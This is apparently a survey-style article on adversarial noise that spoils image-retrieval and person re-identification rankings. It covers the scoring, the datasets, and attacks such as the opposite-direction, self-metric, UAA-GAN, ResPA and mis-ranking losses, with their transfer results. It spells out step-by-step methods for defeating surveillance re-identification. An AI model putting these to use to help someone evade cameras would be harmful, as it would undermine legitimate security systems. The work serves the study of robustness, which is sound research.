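# Ranking-based attacks on image-retrieval queries and how well they transfer to new galleries and models

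## How image retrieval ranks pictures and how an attack on the query is scored

In image retrieval, a user submits a picture, called the query, and the system ranks the pictures in its collection, called the gallery, by their similarity to the query. Two forms of the task have standard test collections and a body of work on attacks. In landmark retrieval, the query shows a building, and the system should return other photographs of it. In person re-identification (re-id), the query is a picture of a pedestrian from one surveillance camera, and the system should find pictures of the same person from other cameras.

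In both kinds of system, a faint pattern of noise on the query can push the right pictures far down the list, so that other buildings or strangers take their place. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) presented *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* as the first attempt to attack image retrieval. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for re-id, citing the worry that criminals might use such noise to cheat surveillance cameras.

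An attacker seldom has access to the network behind a search system or the pictures in its gallery. The attacker therefore has to create the noise with a different network and different pictures, and it has to still work on the target system. Researchers call this transfer. Experiments can measure how much of the damage transfers, but the result also depends partly on how it is calculated, because the same attack can look strong or weak depending on the gallery and the score.

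### From a picture to a ranked list

A retrieval network turns each picture into an embedding (or feature vector), a fixed-length list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of the same building or person are close together and those of different ones are farther apart. *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro* (2017), for instance, took 2,048 numbers per picture from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

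The system can compute the gallery's embeddings in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's embedding, measures its distance to every gallery embedding, and sorts the gallery from nearest to farthest. *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) adds a second pass that moves up gallery pictures whose nearest neighbours overlap with the query's.

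Image-retrieval systems commonly compare embeddings by Euclidean or cosine distance. The Euclidean distance between embeddings a and b is the straight-line distance, √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²). The cosine distance, 1 − (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, although their Euclidean distance is 5. If the system first scales every embedding to length 1, then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b, and both distances put the gallery in the same order. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) also point out this equivalence in *Scalable Person Re-identification*.

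### Scoring the list, and scoring the damage

A match is a gallery picture that shows the same landmark or person as the query. Every other picture is a non-match, except for pictures that a dataset's rules exclude from scoring. The simplest score is Rank-1, the share of queries whose first result is a match.

Rank-1 depends only on the first position in the list, which is a weakness when a query has many matches. The average query in the dataset that Zheng and colleagues built has 14.8 matches, so they scored the whole list with average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. The step form of AP averages the precision at each match, which is the share of pictures down to that point in the list that are matches. The mean of AP over all queries is mAP, which papers usually print as a percentage.

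Suppose a gallery of eight pictures holds three matches, and noise on the query moves them from ranks 1, 2 and 4 to ranks 3, 6 and 8.

| Query | Ranks of the matches | Precision at each match | AP | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 4 | 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 | 0.917 | match |
| Perturbed | 3, 6, 8 | 1/3, 2/6, 3/8 | 0.347 | non-match |

The drop rate is the fraction of the clean score that the attack removes. Li and colleagues define it as (M(x) − M(x̂)) / M(x), where x is the clean query, x̂ is the perturbed query and M is any score of the ranking. Here it is (0.917 − 0.347) / 0.917, or 62%.

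If the noise had left one match at rank 1 and moved the other two to ranks 7 and 8, Rank-1 would not have changed, but AP would still have fallen to 0.554, a drop rate of 40%. The lowest possible AP in this example is 0.276, with the three matches in the last three places, so no attack on this gallery can achieve a drop rate above 70%. The lowest possible AP falls as the gallery grows, which is one way gallery size affects the scores.

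Papers that test several models or datasets summarize the results as a mean drop rate (mDR), but they don't all compute it the same way. For each network, Li and colleagues average fourteen separate drop rates, some for mAP and some for mP@10, the mean share of matches among the first ten results. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, first average mAP over all the target models, before and after the attack, and then compute the drop rate of that average. Suppose an attack cuts one model's mAP from 80 to 40 and another's from 20 to 2. The separate drop rates are 50% and 90%, so the first method gives an mDR of 70%. The second method gives 58%, because the average mAP falls from 50 to 21. It gives more weight to models with higher mAP before the attack. Because of such differences in method, mDRs from different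 papers are not directly comparable.

### The test collections

The usual landmark collections are Oxford5k and Paris6k. The original versions contain 5,063 and 6,392 photographs, with 55 queries each, five for each of eleven landmarks. By 2018 the best systems scored almost perfectly on both, and the labels contained errors. In *Revisiting Oxford and Paris*, Radenović, Iscen and colleagues (2018) had five annotators relabel the pictures, added 15 harder queries to each set, and removed the photographs the queries came from. Revisited Oxford therefore has 4,993 photographs and Revisited Paris 6,322, with 70 queries each. They also assembled about a million distractors, photographs without any of the landmarks, for larger tests.

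The new labels sort the pictures of a landmark into easy, hard and unclear, and the benchmark has three settings. Easy counts only the easy pictures as matches, Medium counts both easy and hard ones, and Hard counts only the hard ones. Pictures that a setting counts as neither matches nor non-matches are dropped from the list before scoring. The clean score, measured before any attack, varies a good deal with the setting. In tests by Li and colleagues, one ResNet-101 model has an mAP on Revisited Oxford of 80.6 under Easy, 63.1 under Medium and 38.5 under Hard.

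Four collections recur in the work on re-id.

| Dataset | Cameras | Pictures | Identities for training | Identities for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 6 | 32,668 | 751 | 750 |
| DukeMTMC (re-id version) | 8 | 36,411 | 702 | 702 |
| CUHK03 | 2 | 14,096 | 767 | 700 |
| MSMT17 | 15 | 126,441 | 1,041 | 3,060 |

Nobody in the test part of these datasets appears in the training part, so a re-id network has to recognise people it was not trained on, a task called open-set. Scoring on Market-1501 ignores pictures of the query person from the query's own camera, because finding the same person a moment later against the same background would be too easy.

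Zheng and colleagues recorded Market-1501 outside a campus supermarket, and its test has 3,368 queries. CUHK03 also comes from a campus. Some papers give its size as 28,192 pictures, twice the figure in the table, because they count both the hand-drawn and the machine-detected crop of each picture. The table uses its newer split, from Zhong and colleagues. MSMT17 is the largest and most varied collection. *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was recorded indoors and outdoors on four days with different weather. The MSMT17 test ranks 82,161 gallery pictures for each of 11,659 queries. The DukeMTMC test has 2,228 queries and 17,661 gallery pictures.

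DukeMTMC's creators no longer distribute it. They filmed around 2,000 people on the Duke University campus in March 2014. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had approved recording in a defined indoor space, with access to the data only on request. The team recorded outdoors and put the data on a public website. Duke took the site down on 25 April 2019 and had no plans to reopen it. Carlo Tomasi, one of the creators, acknowledged both departures from what the board had approved and apologised in a letter published by The Duke Chronicle as *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019).

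Copies and derivatives of DukeMTMC stayed in circulation after its closure. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan treat the closure as a retraction in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, though they note that the makers never clearly told others to stop using the data. They sampled a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its derivatives and found 73 uses in papers from 2020. Ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected to results on the dataset in one submission and suggested removing them or discouraging further use. Research on re-id attacks still relies heavily on DukeMTMC. For example, Bian and colleagues trained all their surrogate networks on it.

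### Why an attack on a classifier does not carry over

Most earlier work on adversarial noise dealt with classifiers. A classifier divides its embedding space into fixed regions, one for each class in its training data, and an attack succeeds when the noise moves the picture's embedding into the region of a wrong class.

Re-id has no such boundary. Many re-id networks train as classifiers, with one output per training person (751 for Market-1501), but at test time the system uses only the embedding. Wang and colleagues stress that the people in the test belong to none of the training classes. An attacker can still push a query from the region of training person 12 into that of training person 300, but this would not necessarily move it past anyone in the gallery.

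Whether shifting a query's embedding harms the ranking depends on what else the gallery contains. Suppose the embedding lies 0.4 from a match and 1.0 from a non-match. If noise moves it by a distance s, the triangle inequality keeps the non-match at least 1.0 − s away and the match at most 0.4 + s away, so the two cannot change places until s reaches 0.3. Adding a second non-match at distance 0.5 changes neither the noise nor the network, but a shift of just over 0.05 in the right direction can then be enough to rank that non-match above the match.

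Li and colleagues list further obstacles. An attack must spoil more than the first result, since the usual scores cover the list. Retrieval networks also accept pictures of many sizes, whereas the usual attacks on classifiers produce noise of one size, and resizing weakens it. Finally, some attacks on a hidden classifier estimate a gradient from its confidence values, which respond smoothly to small changes in the input, but a search engine returns a ranking, which changes in jumps.

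The evidence only partly supports this argument. Li and colleagues also tried a loss from the literature on classifiers, treating clusters of similar pictures as classes. On six landmark models, it lowered the scores by 15% to 62% on average. Losses built around ranking did better on all six, but on the two VGG-16 models the classifier loss came within about six percentage points of the best ranking loss. An attack made for classifiers can therefore do serious damage to a ranking, but not reliably.

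### What the attacker may do

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the query x, and the noise limit ε caps the change to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255 (|δ| ≤ ε). Bian and colleagues use ε = 8 in their tests, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Wang and colleagues generally allow 16, which widens the range to 104–136. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change all of them by the full amount. Because a higher limit allows larger changes, a drop in retrieval score at ε = 16 is not directly comparable to one at ε = 8.

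An attacker can compute δ separately for each query by following the gradient of a loss through a network. Wang and colleagues, and later Bian and colleagues, train a second network, a generator, that takes in a picture and outputs noise suited to it. Li and colleagues look for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for every query. This pattern does not have to be recomputed, but it cannot adapt to each picture.

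All of these need gradients from a network, called the surrogate model. The network the attacker wants to fool is the target model. In a white-box test, the two are the same. In a transfer test, they differ, or the pictures come from a dataset that wasn't used to make the noise.

### What a transfer test changes

An ordinary white-box test already includes some new images, which makes reports of transfer easy to misread. Li and colleagues computed their universal pattern on 1,691 queries from SfM-30k, a separate collection of Flickr photographs, and then added it to the queries of Oxford and Paris. The queries and the gallery were new, but the network was the same. Re-id tests are similar because they split the data by identity. The generator is trained on one group of people and then perturbs pictures of others, which the system compares with a gallery of people who were also absent from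 training. Success on unseen people is therefore no evidence of transfer beyond the white-box case, where the network and its weights stay fixed, as do the cameras in re-id.

Tests can differ in the gallery, the domain of the queries (the cameras, places and lighting they come from), the target's architecture, and the domain of the target's training data. Bian and colleagues have names for the last three.

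- *Cross-model*: the queries still come from DukeMTMC, and the target is a different architecture that also learned from DukeMTMC.
- *Cross-dataset*: the queries come from Market-1501, and the target has the surrogate's architecture but learned from Market-1501.
- *Cross-test*: the queries come from one domain and the target's training data from another, as when a network that learned from Market-1501 has to rank DukeMTMC pictures.

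Bian and colleagues combine these into six settings. Their cross-dataset test changes both the pictures and the network's weights, since a network trained on Market-1501 has different weights from one trained on DukeMTMC, even if the architecture is identical. A weak result there could come from either change, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Cross-test results also need care because re-id networks do badly outside their own domain even without an attack. Wei and colleagues report that a model trained on CUHK03 reached a Rank-1 of 2.0% on PRID, a smaller pedestrian dataset. Bian and colleagues' eight target architectures average 65.0 mAP on clean DukeMTMC queries when trained on DukeMTMC, and 21.6 when trained on Market-1501. A ten-point loss in mAP is therefore a drop rate of 15% in the first case and 46% in the second.

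## Pushing the query's features away from their original position

The simplest objective for spoiling a ranking needs only the query and a surrogate network, without gallery images or true labels. The attacker computes the clean query's embedding, then looks for noise that moves it as far as the noise limit allows. If the network works well, the matches lie close to the clean query, so moving the embedding away from its original position also moves it away from the matches. Whether the matches fall in the ranking still depends on where the non-matches are.

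### The opposite-direction attack

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite-direction feature attack, which they later published in a journal as *U-Turn* (2023). Let f be the embedding of the clean query X, and f′ the embedding of the perturbed query X′. Dividing each by its length gives the unit vectors u and u′. The loss is

J = ‖u′ + u‖²

It equals 4 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it turns the embedding towards −u. The attack runs as follows.

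1. Compute u from the clean query and keep it fixed.
2. Compute u′ for the current picture, and follow the gradient of the loss back through the network to the pixels. The network's weights do not change.
3. Move every pixel value by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
4. Clip the result, so that every value stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.
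5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The number of rounds is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which makes 10 rounds at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16.

Zheng and colleagues write the update with a plus sign, which would normally raise the loss, but their gradient has an extra minus sign, so the update lowers it. Their printed formula also adds each step to the clean picture, which would never move a pixel by more than 1. The iterative method they build on adds each step to the previous picture.

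### Why the attacker needs no gallery

Suppose the noise turns the query's embedding by an angle t, and a match lies at an angle m from the clean query. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so the match is at an angle of at least t − m from the perturbed query. Training the network has already made m small, so the attacker doesn't have to know where the match is.

If a match has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the clean query, the angle m between them is about 37°. After the query's features turn by 90°, their angle to the match is at least 53°, so the cosine similarity is at most 0.6. After a turn of 180°, the angle is about 143° and the cosine similarity is exactly −0.8. The bound guarantees that the match ends up farther away than it started only if the turn t exceeds 2m, which is about 74° here.

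The bound describes the worst case for the attacker, in which the embedding turns straight towards the match and past it. A turn in a random direction does much more harm. Write the match as cos m · u + sin m · v and the perturbed query as cos t · u + sin t · w, where v and w are unit vectors at right angles to u. The cosine between them is then

cos t cos m + sin t sin m (v·w)

In an embedding of 2,048 numbers, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and v·w typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. The cosine is therefore close to cos t cos m. For this match, that product is 0 after a 90° turn and −0.8 after a 180° turn.

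The same formula applies to non-matches, so a random turn multiplies every cosine in the gallery by about the same factor, cos t. After a turn of 60°, a match at 0.8 and a non-match at 0.3 become 0.4 and 0.15, and their order has not changed. At 90° both are near 0, and the formula's small last term decides which comes first. The order reverses only beyond 90°, and the reversal is exact at 180°. A smaller turn can ruin the ranking only if some non-matches lie in the direction of the movement, and a feature-pushing loss contains no information about them.

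The attack cannot fully reverse a query's embedding on the network that Zheng and colleagues mainly attacked. The embedding is the last pooled output of a ResNet-50, which in the standard design averages values after the network has set any negative ones to zero. None of its numbers can be negative, so no two embeddings can be more than 90° apart, and the loss cannot fall below 2. The attack still removed almost all matches from the rankings, which suggests there were plenty of non-matches in the directions it found. The examples that Zheng and colleagues print fit this. A perturbed query of a person in yellow brought up people in light-coloured shorts, and one of a person in red brought up people in purple and some pieces of background.

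### A gradient of zero at the start

Zheng and colleagues give the gradient at the first step as 4u in size, pointing along the original feature. This is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit vector u′. The network, however, outputs f′, and the normalisation in between matters, because lengthening or shortening f′ has no effect on u′. Differentiating through the normalisation gives

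∂J/∂f′ = (2/‖f′‖) (u − (u′·u) u′)

The length of this gradient is 2 sin t / ‖f′‖, which is zero at the clean query, where u′ = u and t = 0. On unit vectors the loss is 2 + 2 cos t, so the clean query is at its maximum. Because the sign of zero is zero, an exact implementation that starts from the clean picture would not change any pixel in any round.

An implementation can move away from the clean query, where the gradient is zero, by first adding a little random noise to the image. The gradient then grows as the embedding turns. The implementation can also leave out the normalisation and minimise ‖f′ + f‖², whose gradient at the clean query is 4f. This initially pulls the embedding straight towards the origin, which alone would not change its direction, but a change to the pixels will hardly ever shorten an embedding without also turning it slightly. Rounding errors can also start the attack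 by accident, because the sign function turns even a tiny nonzero gradient into a full step.

Zheng and colleagues start the attack from the clean image and do not explain how it takes its first step, although their results show that it does. This detail matters for comparisons because the attack runs for very few rounds at low noise limits, so losing one has a larger effect.

### Pushing by distance

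Maximising the Euclidean distance from the clean embedding looks like a different objective. On unit vectors it isn't, because

‖u′ + u‖² + ‖u′ − u‖² = 4

Any change that lowers the first term raises the second by the same amount. The gradients of the two losses differ only in sign, and both losses are flat at the start. This equivalence fails only when the features are not normalised, because an attacker can then increase the distance by making f′ longer, which does not affect cosine ranking.

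The self-metric attack in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) solves the starting problem by moving a copy of the query slightly in a random direction, then pushing it away from the original. Bouniot and colleagues report that it beats the opposite-direction attack by a large margin and that both attacks need only the query image. If both normalise the features, the margin must come from the random start or from settings such as the number of steps, because the identity above rules out the objective as the cause.

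Other attacks push the picture away from a different picture of the same person. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the adversarial metric attack, which maximises the squared Euclidean distance between a query and its matches. The two pictures already differ, so the gradient isn't zero at the start. The paper perturbs the gallery pictures rather than the query, which helps the attacker. If an attacker alters only one person's gallery pictures, the features of the query and the non-matches stay the same, so the matches only have to move farther from the query than the non-matches are. Moving the query instead changes its distance to every picture in the gallery.

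With ε = 5, the attack by Bai and colleagues cut the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 77.52 to 0.367. The mean distance between queries and their true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. If these are Euclidean distances between unit vectors, the mean angle rose from about 47° to about 90°, so the queries again ended up roughly perpendicular to their matches rather than opposite them.

Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, tested both kinds of attack on the query, in a white-box test with ε = 5. On Market-1501, pushing the query away from other pictures of the same person reduced mAP from about 72 to 4.3, and the self-metric attack reduced it to 11.1. On DukeMTMC, the two attacks reduced mAP from 62.3 to 5.8 and 10.4. Access to a real match therefore helps, but an attacker with only the query can still remove most of the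 mAP.

The choice of reference picture also makes some difference. Gong and colleagues replaced the random noise in the self-metric attack with a picture with a random rectangle turned grey. Using one such picture for the whole attack left mAP on Market-1501 at 11.0, practically the same as before, while using a new rectangle at every step lowered it to 9.6.

Bouniot and colleagues also point out that a pure push leaves the direction to chance and can send a picture into a region without any others, where it has to move farther to change the ranking. Their furthest-negative attack therefore adds a pull towards pictures of the person farthest away in the embedding space. In their tests, pushing mattered more at low noise limits, where a weak pull sometimes brought the picture closer to some of its own matches. Pulling mattered more at higher limits, and the combination was always better than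 either alone. However, the attacker needs pictures of the same person and of others. The mis-ranking loss also combines pushing and pulling, but a generator trained with it can then attack a query without such pictures.

### A generator that pushes

A generator can also learn the simple push. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, trained one in this way and called the method UAA-GAN. The loss that does the pushing is

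max(d(x, x′) + margin − d(x, x̃), 0)

Here d is the distance between embeddings, x is the clean query, x̃ is the perturbed query, and x′ is the most distant of the clean query's genuine neighbours in the current training batch. The loss is positive until the perturbed query is farther from the clean query than x′ is, by at least the margin, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The other images determine only how far the perturbed query must move, not the direction, and they need no labels.

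Two further terms keep the noise faint. A reconstruction loss penalises the difference between the original and perturbed pictures, and a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell perturbed pictures from real ones, penalises noise that looks unnatural. The discriminator does not strengthen the attack. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, the attack cut one landmark model's mAP on Oxford5k to 9.1 instead of 9.3, but the noise was easier to see.

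The attack sharply reduced mAP in both tasks. On Oxford5k, using the original rather than the revised labels, mAP fell from 81.8 to 8.0 for a VGG-16 model with max pooling and from 86.2 to 13.7 for a ResNet-101 with generalised-mean pooling. (Pooling condenses a network's map of local features into one embedding.) On Market-1501, a ResNet-50 fell from 72.2 to 1.0.

Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of training pictures hardly mattered. Generators trained on 2,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, did about as much damage as generators trained on 1,691 photographs of landmarks. The ImageNet-trained generators reduced the scores of the two landmark models above to 4.4 and 15.9, though these were still white-box tests.

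Zhao and colleagues also set a generous noise limit, allowing a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the usual scale to 255. They include a control with random Gaussian noise at the same level. This noise lowered the landmark models' mAP by less than three points in most cases, but it did more damage on re-id. The ResNet-50 lost a quarter of its mAP on Market-1501 (from 72.2 to 53.7) and more than a third on DukeMTMC (from 65.0 to 42.1). UAA-GAN causes much larger drops, but at this noise limit some of the drop has nothing to do with its objective.

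### Features against class labels

An attack made for classifiers changes the embedding only indirectly, through the network's last layer. That layer has one weight vector for each person in the training set and uses it to compute that person's score as a weighted sum of the features. Lowering the predicted person's score therefore pushes the embedding away from that person's weight vector. Since the people in the test were not in the training set, this direction may have little to do with where the query's matches are.

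Zheng and colleagues compared their attack with three attacks of this kind. The fast-gradient method lowers the probability of the predicted class in a single large step, and the basic iterative method does so in many small ones. The least-likely-class method raises the probability of the class with the lowest predicted probability. All the attacks had full access to the target. The table gives the remaining mAP at ε = 16.

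| Attack | ResNet-50, Market-1501 | ResNet-50, birds | Part-based network, Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.28 | 19.51 | 77.14 |
| Fast gradient | 5.74 | 4.88 | 24.40 |
| Basic iterative | 7.77 | 5.57 | 52.07 |
| Least-likely class | 3.09 | 4.78 | 50.21 |
| Opposite direction | 0.72 | 1.72 | 21.52 |

On Market-1501, the opposite-direction attack reaches a drop rate of 99%, compared with 96% for the least-likely-class method, so its advantage looks small at this perturbation limit. The advantage is clearer at ε = 8, where the attack reduces mAP to 7.84, compared with 17.93 for the best class-label attack. At ε = 2 the advantage disappears, with an mAP of 63.93 compared with 61.76 for the basic iterative method. The attack runs for only two or three rounds at ε = 2, so a wasted first step may explain this result, although Zheng and colleagues did not test that. In *U-Turn* they describe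 the attack's success rate across five retrieval datasets as consistently higher than that of classifier attacks, but the ε = 2 result is an exception.

The bird pictures come from CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 species. The network was trained on 100 species and tested on retrieving pictures of the other 100. The clean score is low because the species look alike. An mAP of 1.72 is close to the roughly 1% that a shuffled gallery would give, since each species makes up about a hundredth of the test pictures. The class-label attacks leave the mAP well above that.

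Bai and colleagues found a much wider gap when they perturbed gallery images. At ε = 5, an iterative class-label attack left their ResNet-50 with an mAP of 52.93, while the metric attack with the same iterative method left it with 0.367. Attacking the features was more effective in both comparisons, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

The opposite-direction attack's advantage seems specific to retrieval. To see whether the attack was stronger in general, Zheng and colleagues also tested it on classification with the ten-class Cifar-10 image set, where it did worse than the basic iterative method. At ε = 4, the classifier still labelled 27.58% of the images correctly after the opposite-direction attack, but only 4.98% after the basic iterative method.

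The part-based network in the last column is a stronger re-id model that describes different parts of the picture separately. It still had an mAP of 21.52 after the attack, even though the attack used its exact weights, and the one-step fast-gradient method lowered its mAP nearly as much. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result with MGN, another network that combines features of the whole body with features of its parts. UAA-GAN reduced MGN's score on Market-1501 to 11.6, compared with 1.0 for the plain ResNet-50. They suggest that the mixture of global and local features may be the reason, but neither group isolated its effect.

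### How much of the damage transfers

Zheng and colleagues ran one transfer test on re-identification. They computed the noise on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16, then gave the perturbed queries to a DenseNet-121, which has a different design and scored slightly higher on clean queries.

| | Clean mAP | Perturbed mAP | Clean Rank-1 | Perturbed Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 70.28 | 0.72 | 88.56 | below 0.7 |
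| DenseNet-121 (target) | 73.39 | 7.88 | 89.96 | 10.24 |

The attack reduced mAP by 99% on the surrogate, a ResNet-50, and by 89% on the target, a DenseNet-121. Afterward, 2.88% of queries still had a match in the first ten results on the surrogate and 25.71% did on the target. Oddly, this transferred attack did more damage than the direct attack on the part-based network, so a target's design can matter more than whether the attacker has access to it.

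Zheng and colleagues ran this cross-model test only within Market-1501 and did not include the class-label attacks for comparison. The test therefore shows that a feature attack transfers between these two networks, but not that it transfers better than class-label attacks do.

Bai and colleagues tested more target models at the lower limit of ε = 5, though they again perturbed gallery pictures. Noise generated with their ResNet-50 cut the mAP of a DenseNet-121 from 79.08 to 29.42, a drop rate of 63%. It cut the mAP of HACNN, which uses attention to weight parts of the picture, from 75.28 to 43.51, a drop rate of 42%. The drop rate on the ResNet-50 itself was above 99%, so a large part of the effect at this limit was specific to the surrogate.

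In the same experiments, transfer improved without any change to the objective. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' gradients into the next step, lowered the DenseNet-121's remaining mAP from 29.42 to 25.53 and HACNN's from 43.51 to 37.98, though it made the attack slightly weaker on the surrogate. Using several surrogates at once also helped. When Bai and colleagues used momentum to attack a ResNet-50 with noise from other networks, the mAP fell to 22.29 with the best single surrogate and to 14.94 with three surrogates together.

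The surrogate's training also affects transfer, so noise can transfer better in one direction than the other between two networks with the same architecture. Bai and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 with a triplet loss, which compares the distances to a match and a non-match, instead of the usual classification loss. Without momentum, noise from the classification-trained network removed 64% of the triplet-trained network's mAP, while noise from the triplet-trained network removed only 50% of the classification-trained network's mAP.

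In landmark retrieval, Zhao and colleagues trained a generator against each of six models, three with a VGG-16 backbone and three with a ResNet-101, and tested each generator on all six. The averages below show the remaining mAP on Paris6k, with the drop rate of the average in brackets.

| Generator trained against | VGG-16 targets (clean 81.9) | ResNet-101 targets (clean 86.7) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 models | 21.4 (74%) | 39.6 (54%) |
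| ResNet-101 models | 47.8 (42%) | 31.8 (63%) |

Changing the pooling barely weakened the attack. The generator trained against VGG-16 with max pooling lowered the score of VGG-16 with generalised-mean pooling to 15.8, whereas that model's own generator lowered it only to 17.7. Changing the backbone weakened the attack considerably more, and noise from VGG-16 worked better on ResNet-101 than noise from ResNet-101 did on VGG-16. All six models were trained on the same collection of landmark photographs, so these results do not show how well the attack transfers to models trained on other data.

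### Better optimisation with class labels

Much of the research on transfer keeps the class-label loss and improves the search for noise. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example that includes re-id. Its residual perturbation attack (ResPA) is based on the idea that noise can overfit its surrogate. If the loss has a narrow peak at the perturbed picture, a slightly different network may have its peak elsewhere, so the attack fails on that network. The same noise should still work if the peak is a broad plateau instead.

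ResPA also uses the loss at neighbouring pictures to find plateaus, where the loss is high all round. At each iteration, it samples five points around the current picture, takes a short step from each that should lower the loss, and averages the gradients at the sampled points and the points these steps reach. Raising the loss at both sets of points favours plateaus. Earlier methods took the short step along the current gradient, which leads to the steepest spot nearby. ResPA instead steps along the current gradient minus a running average of past gradients, which reduces the influence of any single steep spot.

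For re-id, Peng and colleagues used the surrogate's predicted identity as the label. They computed the noise on a ResNet-50 and tested it on four other networks, all on Market-1501, with a general noise limit of 16. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and the two Swin models are transformers, which use attention to relate patches of the picture to one another. TPA is another recent attack that seeks plateaus. The table gives mAP.

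| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt | Swin | Swinv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.62 | 72.57 | 78.90 | 77.67 | 75.69 |
| Momentum only | 22.20 | 29.39 | 40.95 | 38.11 | 32.66 |
| TPA | 11.30 | 16.09 | 26.12 | 23.30 | 19.20 |
| ResPA | 11.12 | 15.95 | 25.67 | 22.33 | 18.77 |

ResPA's drop rate is 85% on DenseNet-121 and 67% on the Swin transformer, so noise from an older convolutional network does less harm to newer designs, but the harm is still serious. ResPA beats TPA by under half a point on average, and it beats momentum alone by almost fourteen points with the same loss function. Regularising the search can evidently account for a large share of the transfer.

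The DenseNet-121 column can be compared with the test by Zheng and colleagues, who used the same pair of architectures, the same dataset and ε = 16. Their plain feature attack, without momentum or any search for plateaus, reduced mAP to 7.88. On a DenseNet-121 with nearly the same clean score, ResPA reduced it to 11.12, and the class-label attack with momentum alone reduced it to 22.20. This suggests that the feature objective transfers better, but the comparison is not conclusive because the two groups trained their own networks and used different numbers of steps (20 and 10). Peng and colleagues compared only attacks that use predicted labels, so their results do not show how well the same search would work with a feature-pushing loss. Later attacks on re-id do combine feature pushing with training for transfer, by using it within meta-learning.

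## Reversing the order of matches and non-matches with a trained generator

A feature-pushing loss moves the query's embedding away from its original position, and any non-matches lie in that direction only by chance. Wang and colleagues designed a mis-ranking loss that pulls a perturbed picture towards pictures of other people and pushes it away from pictures of the same person. The attacker needs identity labels and a stock of pictures to train a generator with this loss, but the trained generator needs only the query.

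### The mis-ranking loss

The generator trains on batches of 32 pictures. For one perturbed picture in a batch, let D⁻ be the largest squared Euclidean distance from its embedding to any non-match, and D⁺ the smallest squared distance to any match. The loss for that picture is

max(D⁻ − D⁺ + Δ, 0)

where Δ is a margin. The full loss is the sum over the pictures in the batch.

The loss reaches zero only when D⁻ + Δ ≤ D⁺. At that point, even the farthest non-match is closer to the perturbed picture than the nearest match, so every non-match in the batch ranks ahead of every match. This is a triplet loss with matches and non-matches swapped. In ordinary training, the loss reaches zero when the farthest match is closer than the nearest non-match. Li and colleagues had already used a triplet loss to attack landmark retrieval.

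Suppose a query has two matches in the batch, at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and two non-matches, at 1.6 and 2.4. With a margin of 0.3, the loss is 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.5. The later rows of the table show how the loss could fall as the noise improves.

| Matches | Non-matches | Loss | Order of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 | 1.6, 2.4 | 2.5 | both matches, then both non-matches |
| 1.0, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.9 | 1.2 | non-match, both matches, non-match |
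| 1.5, 1.7 | 0.9, 1.3 | 0.1 | both non-matches, then both matches |
| 1.7, 1.9 | 0.9, 1.3 | 0 | both non-matches, then both matches |

In the second row, the first result is already wrong, although the loss has only halved. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps changing the ranking after Rank-1 has failed for this query, which should also lower scores such as AP that depend on the whole list. But a loss of zero guarantees the reversed order only within the batch. A test gallery holds thousands of other pictures, and some of its non-matches will be farther from the query than any in the batch.

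Only two pictures in the batch affect this loss at any moment, the farthest non-match and the nearest match. Write their embeddings as n and m, and the perturbed picture's as f. Then

‖f − n‖² − ‖f − m‖² = 2f·(m − n) + ‖n‖² − ‖m‖²

The ‖f‖² terms cancel, so the gradient with respect to f is 2(m − n). Lowering the loss moves f in the direction from the match to the non-match, and the gradient stays the same until another picture becomes the farthest or the nearest. Unlike the gradient of the normalised feature push, it does not vanish at the clean query. If the network scales its embeddings to length 1, only the component of the gradient perpendicular to f matters, but that component would be zero only by coincidence.

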